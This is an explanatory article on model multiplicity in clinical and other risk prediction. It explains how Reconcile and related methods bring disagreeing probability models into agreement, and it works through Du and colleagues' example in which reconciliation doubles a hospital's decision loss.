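# Why predictive models that nearly agree can still lead to costly decisions

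## From a predicted probability to an action and its loss

Two predictive models can be changed to give almost every person the same probability of an outcome, yet acting on those probabilities can lead to much higher losses than before the models agreed. *Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making* (Du, Ngo and Wu, 2025) proves this with an example of how it can happen under Reconcile, an earlier method for making disagreeing models agree.

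A prediction can lead to a loss through the action someone takes based on it. Du and colleagues use the example of a hospital. A model gives each patient a probability of having some disease, and the hospital uses that probability to decide whether to treat the patient.

### What the probability is about

An individual probability is the probability of an outcome in one particular case, such as that this pathas the disease or that it will rain tomorrow. Each case happens only once, so nobody can measure its probability by repeating it and counting the outcomes. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2023) explains that a hospital can instead count how often the disease occurs in a group of patients. But every patient belongs to many groups (by age, blood pressure, weight, occupation), and the groups have different rates. Philosophers call this the reference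 class problem. Defining the group by everything the hospital knows about the patient does not solve it, because the group becomes too small to give a reliable rate.

Doctors face the same difficulty when they explain a risk. If a model puts a patient's risk of dying within five years at 0.3, the doctor can say that the model predicts 30 deaths among 100 people with the same characteristics. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) observe in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* that neither doctor nor patient knows whether this patient will be one of the 30.

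Roth and colleagues sharpen the point with two imaginary worlds. In one, the probability of rain is 1/2 every day. In the other, God picked a random set of days before time began, and made rain certain on those days and impossible on the rest. The weather records of the two worlds look alike, so we can't tell from them which probabilities are true, however many records we keep.

Statisticians therefore define probability relative to a patient's record x, which contains everything the hospital has recorded about the patient. The true probability p(x) is the share of people with the disease among all patients with record x. A model, or predictor, is a rule f that gives each record x a probability f(x), and the best possible predictor would report p(x) itself. Although p(x) is still the rate of a group, the people who share record x, Roth and colleagues say their results hold however detailed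 the record is. Anyone who thinks x leaves out something important can add it, down to the position of every molecule in the patient's body. p(x) is also well defined in a deterministic world, where it is always 0 or 1 if the record is full enough. In practice, however, a hospital with rich records will see each x about once, so it can't determine p(x).

### Scoring a model without knowing the truth

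Although nobody can check f(x) against p(x) for one patient, it is possible to compare models over many patients. The usual yardstick is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. Lower is better. Here are two invented models, f1 and f2, on four patients:

| Patient | Outcome | f1 | f2 | Squared error, f1 | Squared error, f2 |
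|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Average | | | | 0.125 | 0.125 |

The Brier score is a suitable measure because the true probability p(x) minimises it. For patients with record x, the expected squared error of a prediction f(x) is (f(x) − p(x))² + p(x)(1 − p(x)). The second term is the same for every model, and the first is zero only when f(x) = p(x). So if enough data show that f1 has a lower Brier score than f2, then f2 cannot be the true probability. Roth and colleagues call this an empirical falsification of f2. Equal scores, as in the table, falsify neither model, even though f1 and f2 give quite different predictions for patients 2 and 3.

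Calibration is another check that needs only averages. In general it requires that, among the cases in a stated group, the average prediction matches the average outcome. In the plain version, which the statistician Dawid proposed in 1982, the groups are the cases that received the same prediction: of all patients to whom the model gave 0.3, about 30% should turn out to have the disease. This is a weak demand. If 20% of all patients are ill, a model that gives everyone 0.2 is perfectly calibrated and of no use for telling patients apart. (A different version, decision calibration, forms its groups by the action that the model's predictions lead to.)

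### From the probability to the action

Suppose that treating a healthy patient costs t and leaving a sick one untreated costs 1 − t, with t somewhere between 0 and 1, while the right action costs nothing. Making the two costs add up to 1 is only a choice of unit. For a patient with true probability p(x),

- treating costs t(1 − p(x)) in expectation, since the treatment is needless with probability 1 − p(x);
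- not treating costs (1 − t)p(x), since the hospital misses the disease with probability p(x).

Treating has the lower expected loss when t(1 − p(x)) < (1 − t)p(x), which simplifies to t < p(x). The loss t from needless treatment is therefore also the threshold that the probability of disease must exceed for the hospital to treat. The expected losses of the two actions differ by |p(x) − t|, so choosing the wrong action raises the hospital's expected loss by that amount.

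If t = 0.2 and a patient has p(x) = 0.3, the expected loss is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 with treatment and 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 without it. The hospital should treat the patient, because not treating increases the expected loss by 0.10.

Medicine has used this rule for decades as the threshold model. *How do physicians decide to treat* describes the threshold as the probability at which a physician is indifferent between giving and withholding treatment. *The threshold model revisited* sets out the original version, by Pauker and Kassirer, which starts from four utilities, one each for the sick and the healthy patient, treated and untreated. If treatment harms a healthy patient by H and benefits a sick one by B, the threshold is H/(H + B). The threshold therefore depends on how much worse the wrong action is than the right one, and any harm from the illness that the patient suffers either way cancels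 out.

Thresholds used in practice are often low. For example, doctors typically consider statins when a patient's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease reaches 10%, according to *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size*. If that threshold came from the rule above, a missed case would be nine times as bad as a needless prescription, because (1 − t)/t = 0.9/0.1 = 9.

When both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold t is 1/2 and a wrong choice raises the expected loss by |p(x) − 1/2|. Du and colleagues also treat the two mistakes as equally bad in their example, but they assign each a loss of 1 instead of 1/2. This doubles every loss, so a wrong choice raises the expected loss by |2p(x) − 1|, but the threshold is still 1/2.

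The hospital knows f(x) but not p(x). Its best-response action is the one that would have the lowest expected loss if the model's prediction were true, which means treating when f(x) > t and not treating otherwise. The model's decision loss is the average loss from taking these actions on patients whose illness follows p(x). Some of that loss is unavoidable. Even a hospital that knew p(x) = 0.3 would have an average loss of 0.14 for the patient in the example, because seven times in ten it would treat somebody healthy. Regret is the decision loss minus the loss of someone who knew p(x). Du and colleagues measure regret in their experiments as a "loss gap".

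A patient contributes to regret only if f(x) and p(x) lie on opposite sides of t, and then contributes |p(x) − t|. With t = 0.2 and p(x) = 0.3, predictions of 0.25 and 0.9 lead to the same treatment and no regret, while a prediction of 0.15 adds 0.10 to regret. The Brier score does not jump at t in this way. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) shows that the Brier score averages regret over all thresholds from 0 to 1, whereas a hospital deciding on one treatment has only one threshold.

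### When several models are equally good

The invented models f1 and f2 are a small example of model multiplicity, in which several models have about the same accuracy but make different predictions for individuals. With t = 1/2, the hospital would treat patients 1 and 2 if it used f1, and patients 1 and 3 if it used f2. Patient 2 is the same in both cases, so the difference in her treatment comes entirely from the choice of model.

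*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2020) defines two measures of how much models with similar accuracy disagree. Both compare a baseline model, usually the most accurate one, with competing models whose error rates are at most slightly higher. Ambiguity is the share of people whose classification would change under at least one competitor. Discrepancy is the largest share whose classification would change if a single competitor replaced the baseline. Ambiguity is at least as large as discrepancy, and it can be larger because different competitors can change different people's classifications.

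Their toy example shows how much discrepancy and ambiguity can differ. It has 100 cases in four groups of 25, arranged so that no linear classifier can get all four groups right. Four classifiers tie for best, each wrong about a different group. Any two of them disagree on 50 cases, so discrepancy is 50%. Exactly one of the four misclassifies each case, so ambiguity is 100%.

Marx and colleagues searched for competing models on real data using integer programming, which finds the exact worst case if it runs to completion. In the COMPAS data on rearrest in the United States, they found an ambiguity of 44% and a discrepancy of 17% among linear models within one percentage point of the best error rate. Across eight real datasets, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%. When they only varied the settings of a standard regression package on the COMPAS data, the figures fell to 10% and 7%, so agreement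 among a handful of trained models is weak evidence that all similarly accurate models agree.

The same caution applies to more reassuring results. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) built 78 similarly accurate scoring models for prisoners released in Catalonia. Two randomly chosen models classified a randomly chosen person the same way 91% of the time, and the disagreements clustered near the decision boundary. But all 78 models agreed on only about 70% of people, so the ambiguity within this pool was near 30%.

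A recent study of deep vein thrombosis comes closest to the hospital example. In *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026) used the same six predictors to fit five kinds of model to 6,087 patients with suspected thrombosis, of whom 19% had it. Three of the models (a plain logistic regression, a "ridge" version that shrinks the coefficients, and a neural network) had the same AUC of 0.84. The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. The threshold was set low, at 0.02, because a missed thrombosis can kill. One patient's predicted risk was 0.028 from the ridge regression, 0.012 from the network and 0.011 from the plain regression, so only the ridge regression put this patient above the threshold.

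The ridge model put every patient above the threshold of t = 0.02, while the plain regression put about a quarter of them below it. If a false alarm carries a loss of 0.02 and a miss a loss of 0.98, a rough calculation from the published rates gives an average loss of about 0.016 for the ridge model and 0.015 for the plain regression. The averages are close because roughly 1.5% of the patients the models disagreed on had a thrombosis. That rate is so near the 2% threshold that, by the formula for a wrong choice, either action leads to about the same loss for these patients.

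The neural network looks much worse in the same table. It missed 18% of the thromboses, and about 5% of the patients below its threshold had one. If the network were well calibrated, that rate would be under 2%, because all of these patients had predicted probabilities below 0.02. Yusufujiang and colleagues report good calibration for the network across its range, so either the calibration fails at the low end, where the threshold lies, or the table contains an error. In either case, the size of the gap between the network and its comparator is unreliable.

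Ambiguity and discrepancy count classifications, which for the hospital means actions. Other measures use the probabilities themselves. For example, the prediction range in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) is the spread of the probabilities that a set of good models gives to one case. The two kinds of measure can give different results. *Loss function influence on hyperparameter optimization for observational healthcare prediction models* compared many models whose individual probabilities differed strongly from those of a reference model, but which still classified more than 70% of patients the same way.

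### What agreement between models would mean

When equally good models disagree, it is natural to want to make them agree. Two predictors nearly agree when their predictions differ by at most ε for all but a share η of the population. Roth and colleagues illustrate their guarantee with predictions that differ by at most one percentage point for 99% of people, so ε and η are both 0.01.

They also ask what this offers Kasey, an imagined member of the remaining 1%. They answer that they can say nothing about his true probability, but can promise that few people are in his position, so an institution can afford to send such cases to a panel of experts or to use whichever prediction is more favourable to the person.

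Small differences in predicted risk can also change decisions for people among the other 99%. Riley and colleagues describe a man who would choose a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 0.05. The fitted equation puts his risk at 0.051, but averaging over the uncertainty in the same model gives 0.047. The estimates differ by 0.004, well within an ε of 0.01, yet he would choose a biopsy based on the first and not the second.

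Three claims about a pair of models are easily confused: that they agree with each other, that their losses are equal, and that their losses are low. Agreement concerns only f1 and f2, so the hospital can check it by running both models on the same records, without any diagnoses. It also needs outcomes to compare the losses, and it would need p(x) to know that a loss is low, in the sense of low regret.

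None of these can replace the others. The f1 and f2 of the table disagree about patients 2 and 3, yet with t = 1/2 each leads to one needless treatment and no missed disease, so their losses on those four patients are equal. Now take two models that both give 0.6 to everyone in a population where nobody is ill. They agree perfectly and have equal losses, but the hospital treats every patient needlessly. Models that agree exactly always have equal losses because they lead to the same actions, but models that only nearly agree may not, as the biopsy case shows. Roth and colleagues promise only that the models will agree, not that they will be correct. Each correction in their procedure lowers a model's squared error, but the corrections stop once the models agree, which may be well before either has reached p(x).

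## How disagreeing models are brought to agree

If patient 2 in the earlier table asks why the hospital treated her, "because the model gave you a probability of 0.6" is a poor answer when an equally good model gave her 0.3. Roth and colleagues raise the same problem for high insurance premiums, refused parole and preventive surgery. The problem would seem to disappear if both models gave the patient nearly the same probability.

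The hospital can easily get a single prediction by letting its good models vote, drawing a model at random for each patient, or drawing one at random and using it for everybody. Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, call voting a compromise because the models still disagree as much as they did before. They contrast it with consensus, where the models change in response to evidence that supporters of both models accept.

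Roth and colleagues designed Reconcile to bring models' predictions into agreement. They conclude that people who use it "will rarely face any ambiguity in how they should act". Du and colleagues use their counterexample to argue that models whose predictions nearly agree can still recommend different actions. Their own algorithm, ReDCal, patches models until the recommended actions nearly agree.

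### How a disagreement refutes a model

Suppose f1 and f2 differ by more than ε on at least a fraction η of patients. Reconcile splits these patients into those for whom f1 gives the higher probability and those for whom f2 does.

Without the sorting, opposite disagreements could cancel out. In the earlier table, f1 gave patients 2 and 3 probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, and f2 gave them 0.3 and 0.6. Both models therefore predict an average of 0.45 for the pair, so we can't tell the models apart by comparing that average with the outcomes.

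Within each sorted group all the disagreements point the same way, so the two models' average predictions for the group also differ by more than ε. The hospital can count how many patients in the group had the disease. The observed rate cannot lie within ε/2 of both averages, so at least one model is wrong about the group by at least ε/2. The larger group contains at least η/2 of the population, so with enough data the hospital can measure its rate and refute a model without knowing p(x) for any individual patient.

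Roth and colleagues present this as a way for anyone who distrusts a model to contest it by proposing another. Either the two models nearly agree, in which case there was no serious dispute, or the patients on whom they differ provide the evidence against at least one of them. The idea resembles Aumann's 1976 theorem that two people with the same prior beliefs must agree once each knows the other's conclusions, knows that the other knows, and so on. Here, however, the two sides share only the data, which do not determine individual probabilities.

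Marx and colleagues found many equally good models that disagree, which is compatible with the claim that disagreement always provides a way to improve a model. They compared only linear models. Most training methods search within a fixed family like this, and several of its members can tie for best. Patching a linear model usually makes it nonlinear, so Reconcile can find improvements that a search within the family would miss.

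### Reconcile, round by round

The algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Find the patients on whom f1 and f2 differ by more than ε. If they make up less than a share η of the population, stop.
2. Sort them by which model gives the higher probability.
3. In each group, compare each model's average prediction with the observed rate of disease.
4. Multiply the square of each difference by the group's share of the population, and pick the model and group with the largest result.
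5. Patch that model: add the same amount Δ to all its predictions in the group, so that their average matches the observed rate. Then return to step 1.

Reconcile also rounds Δ to a fine grid and cuts off any prediction that would fall below 0 or rise above 1.

In this invented example, ε = 0.1, η = 0.05 and, for brevity, all patients in a group receive the same prediction.

| Group | Share of patients | Observed rate | f1 before | f2 before | f1 after | f2 after |
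|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| B | 25% | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| C | 50% | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Both models start with a Brier score of 0.2025. They differ by 0.25 in groups A and B. In A, f1 is too high by 0.20, and in B, f2 is too high by 0.20. Each error gives 0.25 × 0.20² = 0.01 in step 4, so they tie and Reconcile may start with either. Suppose it lowers f1 by 0.20 in A. In the next round only B is left, so it lowers f2 by 0.20 there. The models then differ by 0.05 in A and B and not at all in C, so Reconcile stops after two rounds. Both Brier scores are now 0.1925.

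The models are still wrong, however. In group A, f2's predictions remain 0.05 too low. In group C, both models predict half the observed rate, and Reconcile never checked that group because their predictions matched from the start.

### Why the rounds must come to an end

Take one patient in the patched group, with prediction f and outcome y. The patch changes her squared error from (f − y)² to (f + Δ − y)², which is a reduction of

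2Δ(y − f) − Δ².

This is negative for some patients, whose squared error rises. But step 5 set Δ equal to the average of y − f over the group, so the average reduction is 2Δ² − Δ² = Δ². The group makes up a share μ of the population, and predictions outside it stay the same, so the model's Brier score falls by μΔ². In the example, each patch lowers a Brier score by 0.25 × 0.20² = 0.01, which is the drop from 0.2025 to 0.1925.

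As long as the models disagree on a share η or more, there is a group with μ ≥ η/2 in which one model is off by at least ε/2. Step 4 picks a patch at least as good as this one, so each patch lowers a Brier score by at least (η/2)(ε/2)² = ηε²/8 before rounding. Rounding Δ can remove up to half of that reduction, which leaves at least ηε²/16.

A Brier score can't fall below zero. If the models start with scores B1 and B2, the number of rounds is therefore at most

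16(B1 + B2)/(ηε²).

With scores of 0.2 each, ε = 0.1 and η = 0.05, that comes to 12,800 rounds.

This limit is much higher than it needs to be. Unless every outcome is certain, even the true probability p(x) has a Brier score above zero. In the example that score is about 0.187, and using it as the floor instead of zero lowers the limit for the two models to 1,000 rounds. They needed only two rounds because each patch lowered the score by 320 times the guaranteed minimum.

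So far the hospital has known every group's rate exactly, but in practice it must estimate the rates from a sample of new data that neither model was trained on. Roth and colleagues show that, ignoring logarithmic terms, the number of patients needed grows in proportion to 1/(η³ε²), compared with 1/(ηε²) for measuring the rate in a single group of share η. They call this "a remarkably small amount of data", mainly because it does not depend on how complicated the models are.

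With ε = 0.1 and η = 0.05, the explicit formula requires data from roughly 250 million patients to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the final models disagree on less than 10% of the population. The formula covers the worst case, and experiments have worked with far less data, but few hospitals could get enough data to rely on the guarantee.

Running Reconcile again for each additional model would ordinarily require fresh data. To avoid this, Roth and colleagues reserve one data set for a model and add a little random noise to the averages that the algorithm computes from it. The noise keeps successive patches from fitting chance patterns in the sample. The number of challenges from other models that can be handled with one data set then grows exponentially with its size.

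### Agreement without truth

Roth and colleagues use the two rain worlds to explain why "Agreement is Guaranteed; Not Truth". If two forecasters both give rain a probability of 1/2 every day, they already agree, so Reconcile stops before its first round in either world. But in the world where God fixed the rainy days in advance, every one of their forecasts is off by 1/2.

The guarantee also leaves out some patients, like Kasey. The hospital can shrink this group by collecting more data, but halving η takes about eight times as many patients, and no finite amount of data eliminates the group.

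The guarantee that few people are in Kasey's position also depends on the sample. If the hospital's records under-represent people like him, the models may disagree on far more than a fraction η of the patients who come in.

People like Kasey may also be concentrated in one part of the population. Roth and colleagues prove that for any group making up a share s of the population, the two models' average predictions differ by at most η/s + ε. If η and ε are both 0.01, this limit is 0.11 for a group making up 10% of the population and 0.51 for one making up 2%, so the models could still disagree badly about a small minority.

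### What happened in tests of Reconcile

Roth and colleagues published no experiments. Behzad and colleagues wrote the first implementation of their method and ran it on five data sets common in fairness research: COMPAS, the Adult census data on income, German credit records, crime rates in American communities, and the American Community Survey. They used the survey for three tasks: predicting income, a recent change of address, and a long commute.

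The experiments used pairs of models with similar accuracy but large disagreements. Each pair was either two different kinds of model trained on the same data, or the same kind of model trained on separate parts of the data or on separate sets of features. A pair qualified if the models' Brier scores were within 0.05 of each other and their predictions differed by more than 0.2 for at least 5% of cases. Each data set was split into 60% for training, 20% for Reconcile and 20% for testing.

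In all 4,517 runs, Reconcile finished in 1 to 7 rounds. The theoretical limits for the same runs ranged from 344 to 5,256 rounds and averaged about 2,800. The lowest, median and highest Brier scores improved on every data set, and measured disagreement fell to zero in nearly all cases.

The measure counts only predictions that differ by more than 0.2, so the models can still disagree when it is zero, which Behzad and colleagues interpret as complete agreement. For example, it would be zero if one model gave every patient a risk of 0.05 and the other gave every patient 0.20. A doctor who considers statins at a risk of 0.10 would then consider them for every patient using the second model and for none using the first.

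They also extended the method to more than two models with a sequential version, which reconciles two models, keeps one of the results, reconciles that with a third, and so on. Its Brier score was 0.032 lower on average than a majority vote's, and 0.012 lower than either random method's. Where the outcome was a number, they averaged the predictions instead of voting, and averaging beat the sequential version by 0.130. If the hospital only wants a low squared error, it may do better to average its models than to reconcile them.

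The sequential version has an advantage when some of the models are bad. Behzad and colleagues replaced the models in a set with random predictors, one at a time. Two or three were enough to spoil the majority vote, but sequential Reconcile kept giving better predictions until no real model was left. In a related test, they gave one model of a pair random predictions for the second-largest racial group. After reconciliation, the damaged model did almost as well on that group as the undamaged one.

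They also prove that neither reconciled model's Brier score can exceed the better original model's by more than 4ε + 3η. At the settings used in their experiments, this margin is 0.95, which is too large to be useful, since a model that predicts 0.5 for everyone has a Brier score of 0.25. The evidence for robustness therefore comes from the experiments.

The result also depends on the order in which the models enter the sequence. On the Adult data, one order led to a final squared error of 0.155 and another to 0.146. On COMPAS, different orders changed the ambiguity and discrepancy of the reconciled set by more than 0.1, with both measures based on differences between probabilities instead of changed classifications. The hospital no longer has to choose arbitrarily between models, but it now has to choose an order, and patients could reasonably ask about that choice too.

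In another experiment, Behzad and colleagues applied the same procedure to estimates of how much a treatment changes an outcome. The procedure finished within 18 rounds and again removed nearly all of the disagreement it measured.

All of these results concern squared error and disagreement between predictions. Behzad and colleagues do not report decision loss, so their tests do not show whether acting on the reconciled models would have led to smaller losses.

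### Repairing a whole set of good models

Researchers call the set of all models with near-best accuracy a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) proposes three procedures meant to make all the models in such a set agree. They can be used separately or together.

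Pairwise reconciliation is the method closest to Reconcile. It starts with the pairs of models that disagree most and picks the larger of the two sorted groups. It then corrects the model with the higher Brier score in that group. The correction is a weighted mix of a shift towards the observed rate and a shift towards the average prediction of the whole set.

Suppose a model's average prediction for the group is 0.60, the observed rate is 0.40 and the set's average is 0.50. Weighting the observed rate and the set's average equally gives a shift of −0.15, whereas Reconcile would use −0.20. In general, a shift of z lowers the average squared error in the group by 2zΔ − z², where Δ is the observed rate minus the model's average prediction. The smaller shift therefore lowers the error by 0.0375, compared with a possible 0.04. Haghighat and colleagues accept a correction only if it lowers the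 group's Brier score by a preset minimum. They then apply the same shift to new cases on which the two models disagree in the same direction.

Pairwise reconciliation can't help with group C in the example, where both models are wrong in the same way. Local patching is meant for such errors. For each new patient, it finds similar patients with known outcomes and shifts a model's prediction if most of these outcomes lie on one side of the model's predictions for them.

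The size of the shift is questionable, however, because the rule averages only the errors on the majority side. Suppose a model gives 0.45 to a patient and to her five nearest neighbours, one of whom was ill. The observed rate among the neighbours is 0.20, so the natural shift is −0.25. If the rule requires at least 70% of the errors to point the same way, the four healthy neighbours meet that threshold, and the rule shifts the prediction by −0.45, to zero. Haghighat and colleagues check whether a patch raises the Brier score among the neighbours, but here the score falls from 0.2225 to 0.20, so the patch passes the check.

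The remaining procedure, outlier correction, changes the data. If a patient was ill but the models on average gave her a very low probability of illness, the procedure treats the record as an error and relabels her as healthy in the training data. It can then retrain the models. This makes sense when records contain mistakes. But about one in twenty patients with a true probability of 0.05 will be ill, and relabelling these correct records makes the retrained models underestimate the risk.

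Haghighat and colleagues tested the procedures on Adult, COMPAS and the address and commuting tasks from the American Community Survey, using 25 models for each and ten random splits of the data. They counted two models as disagreeing on a case if their predictions differed by more than 0.05, a much stricter threshold than the 0.2 used by Behzad and colleagues. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to a plain average of the 25 unrepaired models, and the percentage change in disagreement relative to the disagreement among those models.

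| Data | Disagreement, pairwise only | Accuracy, pairwise only | Accuracy, pairwise and local patching | Accuracy, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | −99.7% | +0.3% | −0.4% | +0.3% |
| COMPAS | −99.8% | −0.7% | −2.3% | −0.7% |
| Change of address | −90.5% | +1.0% | −0.1% | +0.9% |
| Commute | −96.1% | +2.6% | −2.3% | +2.4% |

Pairwise reconciliation on its own removed most of the disagreement, with little or no loss of accuracy. Haghighat and colleagues recommend combining it with local patching, with or without outlier correction. They write that both combinations are at least as accurate as pairwise reconciliation alone in most settings, but in their own results the combination without outlier correction was less accurate on all four tasks.

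The main argument for local patching is that, used alone, it improves neighbourhood agreement by 6 to 14%. This measure is the average absolute difference between a prediction and the outcomes, 0 or 1, of the 30 most similar cases, so lower scores are better. Unlike with the Brier score, extreme predictions score better than correct ones. If 20% of a patient's neighbours were ill, the correct prediction of 0.20 scores 0.32, while a prediction of zero scores 0.20. A majority vote among the models, which also produces extreme numbers, improved the measure by 24% on the Adult dataset. The improvement from local patching is therefore weak evidence that the probabilities got better.

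Haghighat and colleagues measured decision loss in one special case, without calling it that. They computed accuracy with a cut-off of 0.5, and the error rate at that cut-off is the decision loss of someone with a threshold of t = 1/2 who loses 1 from either mistake. They do not report the loss for any other threshold or for cases where one mistake is worse than the other. If a prediction falls from 0.45 to zero, as in the example of local patching, their accuracy figure does not change, but a hospital with a threshold of 0.10 would stop treating the patient.

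### Agreement without any repair

Models may also come to agree without anyone patching them. Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, ask when two models that trained on separate samples of the same population will give nearly the same predictions. They measure disagreement by D, the average squared difference between the two predictions, and their argument starts from the model that averages f1 and f2. If B1 and B2 are the Brier scores of f1 and f2, and Bavg is the score of their average, then

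D = 2(B1 + B2 − 2Bavg).

The four patients in the earlier table provide a check. Both models had a Brier score of 0.125. Their average predictions are 0.85, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.15, which have a Brier score of 0.1125, so D = 2(0.25 − 0.225) = 0.05. The models' predictions differed by 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, and the average of the squared differences is also 0.05.

The identity means that two models disagree exactly to the extent that averaging them would lower the error. If both are already about as good as any model that could represent their average, averaging can lower the error only a little, so they must nearly agree. The average model is used only in the proof and doesn't have to be built.

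The argument needs one more step for neural networks, because the average of two networks with n internal nodes is generally not a network of that size. A network with 2n nodes can represent it, however, so if training finds nearly the best network of size n, D is at most about four times the amount by which doubling the size would lower the error. Eaton and colleagues prove similar bounds for decision trees that predict numbers, where doubling applies to the depth, and for stacking, which combines separately trained models by linear regression. For gradient boosting, which builds a model by adding k small corrections, they show that disagreement shrinks in proportion to 1/k.

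The hospital can therefore train models of increasing size, plot their errors on held-out data and choose a size at which the curve is flat. However, the near-agreement that Reconcile is designed to produce requires a very flat curve. The share of patients on whom two models differ by more than ε is at most D/ε². Guaranteeing a share of at most 5% for ε = 0.1 this way requires D to be no more than 0.0005, so doubling the size must lower the error by no more than 0.000125. Eaton and colleagues prove that the curve must become that flat somewhere, but their worst-case limit is a size of 2 to the power of 8,000. They expect it to happen much sooner in practice, because the error of large models usually falls along a smooth curve that flattens steadily.

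The error can be high even where the curve is flat. Eaton and colleagues give the example of a pool in which nearly all models are useless and a very rare one is perfect. Two people who each stack a few models from this pool will almost certainly draw only useless ones, so their stacked models will agree closely and predict badly. The error drops only when they draw enough models to find the perfect one.

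Eaton and colleagues do not report decision loss. They extend their bounds from squared error to other strongly convex losses, meaning losses that curve upwards everywhere as a function of the prediction. The extension does not cover the hospital's decision loss for a patient, which is constant except for a jump where the prediction crosses t.

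## Two models that agree exactly and decide worse

In Theorem 2.7 of Du and colleagues, Reconcile makes two models identical but doubles the loss from decisions based on one of them.

The theorem's example is a hospital with two types of patient in equal numbers. One type never has the disease and the other always does. Both models give every patient a probability of disease fairly close to 1/2, but slightly higher for healthy patients than for sick ones.

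The hospital treats anyone whose predicted probability is above 1/2. The first model's predictions are all below 1/2, so a hospital using it treats nobody, which is right for the healthy patients and wrong for the sick ones. Because half of the patients are ill, the predictions are also too low on average, and Reconcile corrects this by raising them all by the same amount. This moves the healthy patients above 1/2 but leaves the sick ones below it, so the hospital now treats all of the healthy patients and none of the sick ones.

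### The example in numbers

Let φ be the gap between the two models' predictions, which is the same for every patient. With φ = 0.1, the example looks like this:

| | Healthy type | Sick type | Average prediction | Brier score | Decision loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True probability | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| f1 before | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.3125 | 1/2 |
| f2 before | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.3025 | 1 |
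| f1 after | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.3025 | 1 |
| f2 after | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.3025 | 1 |

The threshold t is 1/2, and every wrong action has a loss of 1. The hospital makes the wrong decision for half of its patients with f1 and for all of them with f2, because f2 predicts 0.55 for the healthy type, whom the hospital then treats, and 0.45 for the sick type, whom it does not.

Suppose the hospital runs Reconcile with ε = 0.05. The models differ by 0.10 on every patient and f2 is always higher, so the whole population forms one group. Half of this group is ill, which matches f2's average prediction exactly and is 0.10 higher than f1's. Reconcile therefore adds 0.10 to all of f1's predictions, which makes f1 the same as f2, and stops after one round.

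The patch lowers f1's Brier score by 0.01, as the formula μΔ² requires. The squared error rises from 0.2025 to 0.3025 for the healthy patients, but falls slightly more for the sick patients, from 0.4225 to 0.3025. However, the sick patients don't benefit from their better predictions, because the hospital leaves them untreated at 0.45 just as it did at 0.35.

Behzad and colleagues suggest a related problem in a footnote: when the outcome is a number, a patch may carry a prediction past the correct value. They add that this can't happen when the outcome is 0 or 1, as long as the patch goes in the right direction. The outcome in the theorem is 0 or 1, but Reconcile applies one shift to the whole group. That shift is in the right direction only for the sick patients, and it moves the healthy patients' predictions further from the truth.

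Even without Reconcile, the hospital would have treated the wrong half of its patients if it had chosen the more accurate model, because f2 already had the lower Brier score and the higher decision loss before any patching.

### Why a smaller gap does not help

For a general φ, f1 predicts 1/2 − φ/2 for the healthy type and 1/2 − 3φ/2 for the sick type. f2's predictions are φ higher, at 1/2 + φ/2 and 1/2 − φ/2. The average of f1 is 1/2 − φ, so Reconcile raises f1 by φ, which lowers f1's Brier score by φ².

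The healthy patients start φ/2 below the threshold and finish φ/2 above it. They make up half of the population, and the hospital's loss on each of them rises from 0 to 1, so the average loss rises by 1/2 × 1 = 1/2. This increase does not depend on the size of the gap.

| φ | f1 for the healthy type, before and after | Fall in f1's Brier score | Rise in f1's decision loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.45, 0.55 | 0.01 | 1/2 |
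| 0.01 | 0.495, 0.505 | 0.0001 | 1/2 |
| 0.001 | 0.4995, 0.5005 | 0.000001 | 1/2 |

The gap φ must be strictly larger than the tolerance ε, or Reconcile would not start. (The proof also allows φ = ε, but Reconcile only acts on larger differences.) The gap also can't exceed 1/3, because f1's prediction for the sick type would then be negative. So there is an example for every ε below 1/3. The value of η doesn't matter as long as it is below 1, since the models disagree about everybody.

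A hospital therefore can't rule out the problem by requiring closer agreement. With φ = 0.1, a looser tolerance of ε = 0.2 would even have kept f1's loss lower, at 1/2, because Reconcile would have left both models unchanged.

The example still holds after accounting for two practical details. The first is that Reconcile rounds its shifts to a grid. With ε and η both at 0.05, the grid has steps of 1/179, so the shift becomes 18/179, or about 0.1006. The patched f1 then predicts 0.5506 and 0.4506, which no longer match f2's predictions exactly but lead to the same actions.

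A real hospital also has to estimate the rate of disease from a sample. With φ = 0.1, any measured rate between 0.46 and 0.54 leads to the same wrong actions, and a random sample of 1,000 patients gives a rate in that range about 99% of the time. Smaller gaps need larger samples, because the measured rate has to be closer to 1/2.

### The eight patients

Du and colleagues introduce the problem with a figure showing eight patients, again with a threshold of 1/2. The two models have almost the same squared error but give patients 3 and 6 very different probabilities. After Reconcile, the models agree about all eight patients. But the updated f1 recommends treating patient 3, whereas the original f1 had correctly recommended no treatment. If no other action changes, the hospital's average loss rises by 1/8.

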